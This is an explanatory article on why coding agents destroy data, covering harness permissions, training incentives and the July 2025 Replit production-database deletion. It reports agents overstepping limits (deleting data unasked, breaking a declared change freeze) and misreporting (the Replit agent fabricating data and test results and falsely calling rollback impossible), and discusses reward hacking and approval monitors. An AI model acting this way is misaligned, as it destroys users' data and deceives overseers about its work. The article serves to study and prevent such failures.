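# Destructive actions by deployed coding and operations agents, and whether training explains them

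## Coding agents, the permissions they run with and how they are trained

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. People use these agents to fix bugs, tidy code and run servers, and since 2025 some agents have deleted data their users needed while doing such routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a small example, adapted from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by agents. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in git, the program most developers use to keep the history of their code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

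The agent had a vague request, enough access to act on it, and too weak a tendency to stop and ask. Each of these three facts suggests a different explanation for what went wrong. No attacker was involved, and nothing malfunctioned.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to run a tool, typically a shell command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds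 of commands.

The agent therefore gets all its information about the machine as text. Codex opens a session with a short description of the environment that gives the working directory and the type of shell. The agent has to find out whether a connected database is live or a scratch copy, usually by running another command.

The user's instructions are text in the same prompt, and they can be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model to process and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in its documentation of permission modes for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a restriction such as "don't push" can disappear this way, because the automatic check that enforces the restriction rereads the conversation each time to find it.

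### What the commands destroy

Software teams usually keep several copies of a system. Production is the live copy, with the data that real users depend on. Staging is a test copy, where a mistake wastes an afternoon at most. The same command works on both, and often a single setting determines which one it reaches. That setting may be the address of a database or the credential (a password, key or token) sent with the command. A server that receives a valid credential carries out the command regardless of who or what sent it.

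Recovering lost data depends on having a copy of it. A backup is a copy kept for this purpose, ideally stored apart from the original. A snapshot is an image of a disk or database at one moment. It is quick to restore from, but it is often kept in the same cloud account as the original, so a command run with enough permissions can delete both.

Four commands stand for most of the damage agents can do:

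- `rm -rf build` deletes the directory `build` with everything in it, asks no questions and leaves nothing in a recycle bin. Small slips change the target. `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties whatever directory the variable `DIR` names, and if `DIR` happens to be blank, the deletion starts from the top of the file system.
- `DROP TABLE customers` tells a database to remove a table and all its rows. Once the database has committed the change, the rows normally come back only from a backup or snapshot.
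- `terraform destroy` belongs to Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. The command tears down everything that Terraform manages under that description, which may include servers and databases. It asks for confirmation unless a flag turns the question off.
- `git reset --hard` puts a project's tracked files back to a saved version and throws away the edits made since. Git can usually recover work that somebody had saved to its history, but often not the rest.

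Developers run all of these in ordinary work, so a harness cannot forbid them outright. Claude Code's automatic check blocks `git reset --hard` and `terraform destroy` by default, along with any recursive forced delete whose target is a variable with no visible value. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to lift such a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. The harness also runs `git status` to list any unsaved work before a command that would discard it. An agent could run this read-only command unprompted, and much of the argument over these incidents is about why agents sometimes skip such a simple check.

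### Permission settings

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes two controls on what an agent may do. The sandbox sets technical limits on the agent's commands, such as which directories they can write to and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the harness must stop and ask a person. In Codex, the operating system enforces the sandbox. OpenAI's account of the Windows version explains that each command launches with reduced permissions, which every process it starts inherits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals &amp; security* lists the usual combinations of sandbox and approval policy, which range from restrictive to permissive.

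| Setting in Codex | What the agent can do unasked | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions | A person approves edits, commands and network use |
| Approval for untrusted commands | Read and edit files, run known-safe read commands | A person approves any other command |
| Workspace writing (the usual default) | Read, edit and run commands inside the project directory | A person approves edits elsewhere and network use |
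| Auto-review | The same as workspace writing | A second agent approves or denies the request |
| Full access | Anything the user's own account can do | There is no sandbox and no approval step |

Claude Code has a similar range of permission settings. Its equivalent of full access is "bypass permissions", though by default the harness still stops commands it recognises as deleting the home directory or the root of the file system. In "auto mode", now the default for interactive sessions, a second model handles approvals and blocks actions that go beyond the request. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

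The harness enforces permissions, while instructions in the prompt only influence what the model attempts. Anthropic tells users that writing an instruction does not change a permission. The technical limits also have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's shell commands but not outside services the user has connected, which must enforce their own limits. Codex always asks before making a destructive call to one of these services if the service has labelled the call as destructive.

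Many people run agents with the limits loosened. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to default settings that interrupt people over mundane network calls, which leads users to switch to full access or write rules so broad that they amount to it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from work inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, and the reviewing agent denied seven of them.

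Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. Most of the permission prompts were probably harmless, and a high approval rate alone does not show inattention, but it does make an approval weak evidence that anyone considered the command. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), looked into reports of unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6 and found that most had happened in full-access mode with no sandbox.

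### How reinforcement learning on coding tasks works

The model inside a coding agent first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

*Sandman* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for such training, describes one attempt in full. The task consists of a written bug report, a snapshot of the code, a template for a container (a temporary computer) and a set of tests. The trainer starts a fresh container from the template, and the agent works there over many turns, running commands and editing files. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch (the changes to the code), applies it in a second, clean container and runs the tests, which determine the reward. The trainer then releases both containers, discarding any state the agent left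 behind.

The reward can be as blunt as a single bit. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, an attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. *Sandman* turns rewards into training with a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, attempt *i* with reward *r* gets the score

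$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. That score applies to the whole attempt, so every command in a passing run becomes somewhat more likely, including the ones that contributed nothing.

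The agent's reward therefore depends on what the tests can detect. In the setup *Sandman* describes, only the patch leaves the first container, so an agent that wiped an unrelated directory on the way to a correct patch would get the same reward as one that didn't. An agent that deletes the compiler or its own half-finished work will probably fail the task, but the container holds no customer records and has no users who would be upset by a deletion. Destructive commands do come up in such runs. *What Broke & Why* warns that "a free-acting bash agent will explore dangerous commands", and its containers have no network connection, partly to keep the agent from doing harm.

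In most other respects developers try to make training resemble real use. *LEGO-RL* (2026) runs an unmodified coding harness inside each temporary environment. To prevent cheating on the score, it also hides the project's history during the attempt and puts the network restrictions out of the agent's reach. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its first Composer model with its own product's tools, in what it says were hundreds of thousands of simultaneous cloud environments. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes training the successor with large-scale reinforcement learning that closely emulates the real Cursor environment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits much of the result to that close match. It also mentions rewards for behaviour, so training may reward more than passing tests.

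OpenAI used the same kind of training for two earlier coding models but deployed the second in a riskier setting. It released the first, codex-1, in May 2025, after training it on real-world coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The deployed agent worked in a temporary cloud container with no internet access. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) says that if Codex ran on a user's own computer, its mistakes could include "accidental data destruction". By September 2025, its successor, GPT-5-Codex, ran on users' computers as well as in the cloud. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes its training in nearly the same words as codex-1's. Local commands ran in a sandbox by default, but users could approve a command to run outside it.

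The codex-1 document also shows that an agent's habits respond to what the reward covers. Early versions often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. OpenAI added training environments with missing files and other surprises, penalised results that did not match the agent's actions, and rewarded the agent for admitting what it could not do. On a synthetic test, the agent then correctly reported failure in 85% of cases, up from 15%.

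### Three kinds of deletion

Reports of agents destroying data include events that need different explanations. In some, the user asked the agent to delete a specific table, the agent did so, and the user later regretted it.

In other cases the agent acted as though the deletion was authorised or harmless when it was neither. The branch clean-up is one example. In another, also from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Anthropic divides such cases by cause. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something in the way. An agent making an honest mistake is wrong about a fact, for instance mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

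In the remaining events, an agent deleted data against an explicit instruction. In July 2025, for example, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes. A vague request cannot explain these deletions, but they might have happened because the instruction was no longer in the agent's prompt.

It is hard to tell an authorised deletion from a mistaken one, even with the whole session available. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real overeager actions, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite history. In later work on real sessions, Anthropic used separate scales for how severe the harm was and how explicit the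 user's request was, which at least keeps a large loss from counting as proof that the agent disobeyed.

Deliberate attacks, in which an outsider plants a destructive instruction in something the agent reads, are a separate problem, as Willison also treats them, and fall outside the subject here. What needs explaining is why agents delete things that nobody asked them to delete, or that somebody told them to leave alone. There are four candidate explanations, and a single incident can fit more than one:

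- Learned carelessness: training in disposable environments, where deleting the wrong thing cost nothing, made agents less likely to check before acting.
- Unclear instructions: the request left room for a reading in which the deletion was part of the job.
- Excessive permissions: people gave agents credentials and settings that let one wrong command reach data that mattered.
- Capability error: the agent was trying to do the right thing and got a fact wrong, such as a path or the database it was connected to, as a tired engineer might.

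## How training without consequences could teach careless deletion, and what rival explanations predict

Learned carelessness is a chain of five claims, and the explanation fails if any of them is false:

1. The grader scores the task and takes no account of bystander data, meaning files and records that the task does not concern.
2. Checking what a command will hit costs time or tokens, and the trainer charges for them.
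3. Among attempts that pass the tests, the ones that skipped the check therefore score as well or better.
4. Reinforcement learning makes skipping more common.
5. The habit carries over from disposable environments to machines that hold real data.

The closest published argument, in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2026), is about giving up rather than deleting. Suppose a model in training runs out of legitimate ideas for a coding task, and the environment has no simulated user. Reporting that it is stuck can never earn a reward, while carrying on sometimes does, so a model trained in many such environments could learn to "never stop, no matter what". Adding simulated users might not fix this, because the people who build environments probably disagree about when a model should come back with a question, and carrying on is the safest choice across their environments.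 1a3orn calls these guesses speculative and has no direct evidence about how well developers simulate users. The argument tries to explain cheating, but asking before a deletion is also a way of coming back to the user, so the same gap in training would discourage that too.

*we need to rl less* attributes the problem to task difficulty, because tasks at the very edge of a model's ability leave room for nothing except completing them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that simulators remove the external consequences of a mistake. It considers simulators fine to use, but sees a danger in forgetting "which uncertainties the simulator removed". It recommends that, before deployment, agents move to environments that reset only partly.

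### What graders measure

Programmers distinguish the postcondition, that the requested change happened, from the frame condition, that nothing else changed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two graders enforce both. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena is a set of browser tasks in business software. Researchers use both to train agents. Abrich took correct runs, planted errors in them by hand and ran the graders on the results. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but accepted six runs that repeated a payment request or queued the same song twice. When WorkArena's grader ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that filled in a form field the task hadn't mentioned.

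These gaps are too narrow to establish the first claim. They all involve additions, and the tests for the payment task do check that existing requests are still there and unedited. Abrich also wrote the errors after reading the graders' code, so the counts show that such gaps exist but are little evidence of how common they are. The gap is wider in coding tasks, because the tests cover only the patch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks scoring only the finished task cannot detect when an agent completes it but also does things the user didn't allow.

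Training for success might still teach agents care if careful agents succeed more often, but models seem able to become good at tasks without becoming careful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate varied 4.7-fold between models with comparable task success. The comparison cannot show whether training or something else produced the differences.

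### A worked example

Suppose that checking a command costs an agent 0.02 of reward, that an unchecked command deletes the wrong thing once in 1,000 actions, and that a check always catches the error. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of a wrong deletion, *L* the loss it causes and *c* the cost of checking, then checking pays when

$$pL > c$$

| Setting | Cost of checking | Expected loss from skipping | Better policy |
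|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.02 | 0.001 × 0 = 0 | Skip the check, by 0.02 |
| Deployment | 0.02 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | Check, by 0.98 |
| Training where checks are free | 0 | 0.001 × 0 = 0 | Neither |

Checking is worthwhile when the loss from a wrong deletion exceeds 20 (0.02 divided by 0.001). The loss is far above 20 in deployment and far below it in training.

The last row is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the reward penalizes neither wrong deletions nor checks, both policies score the same and training favors neither. Abrich concludes the same about the duplicate payment requests, writing that "The reward is indifferent", so training would neither correct a model that made them nor encourage it to make more. A model that had learned to check from text written by careful engineers would have no particular reason to stop. The absence of consequences therefore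 cannot create a careless habit by itself. Something must also discourage checking, most likely pressure for speed and pressure to keep going.

### Pressure for speed and persistence

Some developers do charge for length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Cursor's penalty as

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where *x* is a weighted combination of the tokens the model writes, the output it gets back from tools, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Running a check adds to most of these. One more unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which shrinks as the attempt gets longer. With invented values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, an extra unit costs 0.5 when *x* is 3 but only 0.1 when *x* is 99. Cursor intended this, since it wanted quick answers to easy requests. But "delete the old branches" is an easy request, and if a penalty of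 this shape does teach carelessness, short clean-up jobs are where it should show first.

Other penalties leave room for a check. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task whose reference solution takes four tool calls has a budget of six, so an agent can make two extra calls without penalty. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, describes a penalty that applies only to successful attempts that exceed a token allowance. Under either rule, an agent can often run `git status` without being penalized. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

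A small penalty for checking can also have a large effect on training. Group relative policy optimization divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which magnifies small differences when the rewards are close together. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass, and four of them lose 0.02 for running checks. The rewards are 1.00 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the normalized scores are +1 for skipping the checks and −1 for running them, a strong signal against checking. If only two of the eight pass, one with a check and one without, their scores are about +1.71 and +1.76, which are nearly the same. The recipe in *FrogNano* drops any group in which every attempt had the same raw result, so it would exclude the group where all eight passed. Two developers with the same grader and the same length penalty could therefore produce agents with quite different habits.

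Training can reinforce skipping a check only if the model sometimes skips it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more. Nearly any model will sometimes run a command without checking first, so this condition is easy to meet here.

Pressure to keep going may discourage an agent from asking a person, the check that sets it back most. In an environment where nobody can answer, a question may end the attempt with no reward. Rewards can also encourage questions. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* reports that Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

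### Why training also teaches some care

The most serious objection to the idea that training teaches careless deletion is that disposable environments do penalize some deletions, such as deleting the source file the agent is supposed to fix. Over many attempts, an agent ought to become more careful with `rm -rf`. Many checks also help the agent do its task. For example, listing a directory before working in it usually gives the agent information it needs.

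The hypothesis remains viable in a refined form, which predicts that agents will take care with graded files and neglect everything else, including a user's unsaved edits, a neighbouring project, a colleague's branches and the only snapshot of a database. This version is easier to test because a generally sloppy agent would also damage graded files, while an agent with this particular habit would not.

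The worked example suggests that even graded files get less protection than one might expect. In the simplest scheme, an attempt can lose at most its whole reward of 1. If one action in 1,000 is a wrong deletion, the expected loss per action is 0.001, well below the 0.02 of reward lost by checking. Checking increases expected reward only when an unchecked command has more than a 2% chance of ruining the attempt. Training like this would teach caution about obviously dangerous commands but very little about the rare accidents that destroy production databases.

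Some training setups also protect graded files in ways that make it harder for agents to learn not to delete carelessly. To stop agents from cheating, the setup in *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores protected test files, so changing or deleting them doesn't affect an agent's score. *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering dangerous commands inside the training container, also partly to prevent cheating. A blocked command wastes a turn, which discourages it a little, but the agent never sees the damage the command would have done. Developers can also put the missing consequences back. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI rewarded a model for preserving a simulated user's edits.

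Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, offer some evidence that more practice alone does not produce general caution. They adapted a set of small grid games so that the agent receives a visible reward while researchers track a hidden safety score. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled early on strategies that already earned reward. The models were small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The four games used for this training did not include Sokoban, the one about irreversible side effects, so the result does not show whether the same pattern holds for deletion.

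### Whether the habit would carry over

A habit learned in training matters only if it carries over to deployment, and it may not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that small models that had learned to ask for confirmation before risky calls tied the habit to specific tool names, and lost much of it with tools they had not seen. Carelessness might be just as narrow, in which case an agent would skip checks mainly in places that resemble its training containers. But care would then be narrow too, so an agent that learned to be cautious with source files might not be cautious with a cloud database.

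*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports an effect closer to the loss of caution that learned carelessness requires. Training models to search for answers weakened the safety behaviour they had acquired earlier, and a targeted penalty during training restored it without reducing accuracy. However, that behaviour was avoiding harmful searches, which is quite different from checking a path before deleting it.

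Ordinary coding practice does not always erode good behaviour, however. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured how often two models cheated on coding tasks that they could not solve honestly. After standard reinforcement learning on coding, cheating fell on one benchmark. On another, it stayed at 0.5% for one model and rose to 6.4% for the other. When training deliberately rewarded cheating, those two rates were 52% and 13% instead. The behaviour that training rewarded mattered much more than whether the models trained on code.

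Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise calls environments that reward cheating, or that are impossible to solve without it, "disproportionately large contributors" to misbehaviour, though not the sole cause. Learned carelessness has a weaker force behind it. Nobody rewards the agent for deleting bystander data, and the trainer merely fails to charge for it. One should probably expect a smaller effect than the effect of rewarded cheating, unless the pressure for speed is strong. (An agent might also delete real data because it takes the production system for another disposable one, which would require no careless habit.)

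### Three factors in a lasting loss

A careless command does lasting damage only if the harness and the server carry it out and nobody can reverse the result. The chance of a lasting loss is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{lasting loss}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{irreversible} \mid \text{carried out})$$

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes attempt risk, which covers the agent's blocked calls, from effect risk, which covers real changes.

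Learned carelessness, unclear instructions and capability error all make an agent more likely to attempt a destructive action. Permissions affect whether the attempt succeeds. Whether the loss lasts depends on backups, and also on permissions if the agent's credential can delete the snapshots. How lasting the loss is can vary greatly with the same model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, every change was held for review, and the agent corrected the problem itself in eight of the tasks.

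Because the factors multiply, the shares of the losses that could be prevented by fixing each one can add up to more than 100%. In another invented example, an agent attempts a wrong deletion in 1 of 2,000 sessions, permissions let 10% of those through, and 40% of the completed deletions are irreversible, so a lasting loss occurs in 1 of 50,000 sessions. If a careless habit then doubles the attempts and the user switches to full-access mode, which lets everything through, the rate rises to 1 in 2,500. Removing the habit would prevent half of these losses, and restoring the old limits would prevent 90%. Those shares add up to 140%, so no single figure describes how much of the damage is "due to" training.

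Real cases mix the causes in the same way. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, attributes the GPT-5.6 file deletions to full access combined with an "honest mistake", in which the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and then deleted the real one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding sessions in general to overeagerness and to assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. It also describes a session in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, killing active processes and possibly destroying unsaved work. Looking in the wrong place is a capability error, treating the authorisation as transferable is overeagerness, and the model's access to the other machines is a matter of permissions.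 A habit from training could explain why the model didn't ask, but the events described can be explained without one.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Single incidents fit too many explanations, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and count attempted destructive actions, including blocked ones, because counts of lasting losses mix all three factors together.

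In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents caused unauthorised side effects in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, against an average of 8.4% on the others. Unclear instructions could explain this gap, but so could a careless habit, because an agent with that habit would also do most of its damage where nothing in the request stops it. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that once the prompt spells out what is allowed, the agent can match commands against that text and no longer has to work out the limits for itself. A fall in deletions after a clear warning therefore doesn't rule out a habit learned in training. A better test is whether the agent is also careful with data the warning didn't mention.

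Comparisons between model generations have a different weakness, because stronger models have often also had more reinforcement learning. A stronger model should make fewer wrong deletions if they are capability errors, but at least as many if they come from learned carelessness, and the two effects could cancel out.

The agent's written reasoning is sometimes more direct evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than its predecessor did, which makes them easier to detect but does not necessarily mean there are more of them. A statement such as "the user said to clean up, so this is covered" suggests that the agent interpreted its instructions as permission to delete. Reasoning that never mentions checking is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lost the habit of checking or may never have known that the command was dangerous.

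The predictions below assume that only the item in the left-hand column changes.

| Change or observation | Training habit | Poor instructions | Permissions | Capability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning of the same kind | More skipped checks on ungraded data, with graded files still safe | Little change for the same vague request | The same share of attempts gets through | Fewer errors as skill improves |
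| Clearer instructions | Fewer deletions of data the user names, little change for the rest | A large fall | No change in what a command can reach | Little change, because the agent still gets the fact wrong |
| Stronger models | No fall unless the reward also changes | Some fall, if the model infers intent better | No change in reach | A clear fall |
| Reasoning just before the command | No mention of what else the command could hit, or a noted risk that the agent passes over | A reading of the request that covers the deletion | Nothing distinctive | A confident false belief about the path, database or owner |

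## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Replit is a website where people build apps by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of an app whose user had told it to change nothing without permission. The user, Jason Lemkin, invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. Outsiders know the case almost entirely from the posts and screenshots he shared on X during the project and from the reply of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

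### The trial and the freeze

Lemkin started building the app on 10 July, according to the timeline in Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025), which was compiled from Lemkin's posts. He doesn't write code, so every change went through the agent. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. At first he was delighted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a 17 July post in which he reported $607.70 in extra charges over three and a half days and said he wasn't even mad about it.

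Rebholz notes that on 13 July, five days before the deletion that made the news, the agent added invented people to the app's database and overwrote the database without asking. Lemkin responded by trying to preserve each day's progress and by declaring freezes, periods in which the agent was not to change the app.

Lemkin put the freeze in writing in more than one place. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports from the screenshots that `replit.md`, the file of standing instructions for the agent, contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and another requiring the agent to show all proposed changes first. Lemkin also said he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but the sources disagree about what. In The Register's report, the remark follows a complaint about 4,000 fictional people in a database. SaaStr's account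 connects the eleven warnings to code changes during a freeze. Neither source connects them to the command that emptied the database.

On 18 July Lemkin found the database empty. Most reports call this day nine of the project, but Gil puts the deletion on day eight in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Lemkin had worked past midnight, so both counts may refer to the same session.

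In the screenshots transcribed in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first reported the loss as something it had discovered. It wrote that the system had worked at the last login but the database now "appears empty", which suggested that something had cleared the data in between. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin later asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and listed its faults. Asked to rate the severity, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

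Masad replied publicly on 20 July, confirming that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. He said, "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

### What rests only on the agent's messages

Masad's confirmation is the best evidence that the agent caused the loss, because Replit could check its own systems. Most of the vivid details have not been confirmed in this way.

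The figures of 1,206 executives and 1,196 or more companies come from the agent's message, although news reports and SaaStr repeat them as fact. The agent called these records real, but it had also been adding invented people to the database for days, and nobody has published an independent count of the genuine entries. Lemkin said that real data was lost, so some entries were genuine, but he also described the project as a demo app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent, by contrast, described business operations as "completely down" and personal data as permanently lost.

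The agent's own word is also the only evidence that it "panicked". According to heise online, the agent gave this explanation before Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the whole database, so that question did not prompt the explanation. Even so, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. In a message quoted by 80 Level, the agent also wrote that Lemkin had immediately told it to stop, but too late. This fits badly with the rest of the story, because he seems to have come back to an empty database, and one of his first posts asked whether Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now". He may have objected to a command late at night and discovered its effect only when he returned, or the agent may have made up the exchange.

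heise online describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` because the database appeared empty. That command runs whatever script a project has stored under the name `db:push`. By convention, the script changes the layout of the tables in the connected database to match the layout defined in the code. Developers use it routinely while building an app, but it can destroy data, because matching the layout may mean dropping a table or a column. The agent also stated that it had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones, which would be consistent with a command of this kind.

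But if the database already looked empty before the command ran, the command cannot be the reason it looked empty. The agent's query may have been faulty or reached the wrong table, and the agent may then have destroyed good data while trying to repair a problem that did not exist. Or an earlier action may have already removed the data, in which case the agent blamed the wrong command. The published messages don't show which happened, and The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

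### The rollback that the agent called impossible

When Lemkin asked whether he could undo the deletion, the agent claimed to have destroyed every version and told him that rollback didn't cover databases. On 19 July he reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same recovery, in which Lemkin used a tool that Replit provided.

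Replit (2025) had announced its rollback tool, a "time travel" feature, in its May release notes, two months before the deletion. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how it works. Replit's database supplier, Neon, records every change to the data and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. Each checkpoint in an app's history corresponds to a moment in that record. When a user rolls back to a checkpoint, Replit restores the code and replaces the current database with a Neon branch of the database as it stood at that moment. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described the feature, including the rollback of database changes, and suggested that Lemkin had simply failed to read the manual.

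That is a little harsh on someone who was not a programmer and was asking the product's own assistant. It does show, though, that the agent's statement was false at the time, though not necessarily a lie. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's statement that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent may therefore have been guessing from how databases usually behave, since a dropped table usually can't be recovered without a backup or a snapshot.

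The false statement could have made the deletion permanent, because the history might have expired if Lemkin had believed it and left the database alone for more than a week. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent. Even after the data was recovered, Hackaday wrongly told its readers that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

### Fabricated data and test results

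The deletion and the agent's series of fabrications were different failures, and most of the fabrications came first. Much of the coverage conflates them, partly because Lemkin described both as lying. Gil reports that by day four the agent had produced fake reports and people who didn't exist, and had built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. On 16 July it acknowledged making up test results with values written directly into the code. The next day Lemkin complained that it was covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of a program).

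In each case the agent made unfinished work look finished. A model could learn this from a grader that is easy to fool, and OpenAI had to train early versions of codex-1 to stop doing something similar, claiming success on impossible tasks. But faking test results is weak evidence of whether an agent checks what a database command will affect, so the fabrications should not count as support for a training explanation of the deletion.

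On 13 July, the agent overwrote the database with fake entries. If the overwritten records had mattered, this would have been a destructive action as well as a fabrication.

### The technical conditions

Three features of the setup turned an unwanted command into the loss of live data.

The freeze was only text, and the harness did not block commands that violated it. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. There was also no discussion-only mode, so Lemkin had to plan and ask questions where the agent could edit the app. On 20 July he posted that such tools offer no way to enforce a code freeze. He added that seconds later, the agent broke the freeze again in their first exchange of the day.

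A Replit announcement reproduced by PulseAugur states that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. SaaStr admits that the team had never considered that the preview and the live app might share a database. According to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, this arrangement made database changes simpler because nobody had to carry them over from a test copy to the live one. It also meant that ordinary development commands took effect on live data immediately.

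The agent could write to that database directly. Replit had already begun to limit its agent in other ways. In a security post on App History from around May 2025, Replit said it was sandboxing the agent at the operating-system level to keep it from accidentally erasing key files. That kind of sandbox protects files on the machine, but not a database on a remote server.

Luckily, the shared database probably also made recovery easier. The documentation that The Stack quotes describes rollback as restoring the development environment. Because the live app used the same database, the rollback restored its data too.

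### What Replit changed

Masad said that his staff had worked through the weekend, and most of the announced changes came within days. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* presents them as measures to prevent a repeat of Lemkin's case. They reduce either the chance that the system permits a wrong command or the chance that the command's effects last, which are two of the three factors in a lasting loss.

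| Change | Factor it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Permission, because the agent works on the development copy by default | Some older apps went on sharing a database |
| A planning mode in which the agent makes no changes to the code | Permission, while the user has the mode switched on | A freeze still depends on text when the agent is in its building mode |
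| One-click restore of the whole project | Recovery | The user has to notice the loss in time |
| Better access to Replit's documentation for the agent | Recovery, through more accurate advice | The agent can still misread or ignore what it finds |

Separating the databases matters most, because it works even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Replit first released the separation as a beta for new apps and planned to extend it to everyone. In 2026, some published apps that began as copies of other apps still used an older shared development database, and Replit scheduled those databases to be shut down on 8 June.

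Separating the development and production databases also made recovery slightly more complicated. According to Replit's later documentation, a rollback does not change the database by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but restoring the production database to a chosen moment requires a separate procedure. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since an agent confined to the development database should rarely make that procedure necessary.

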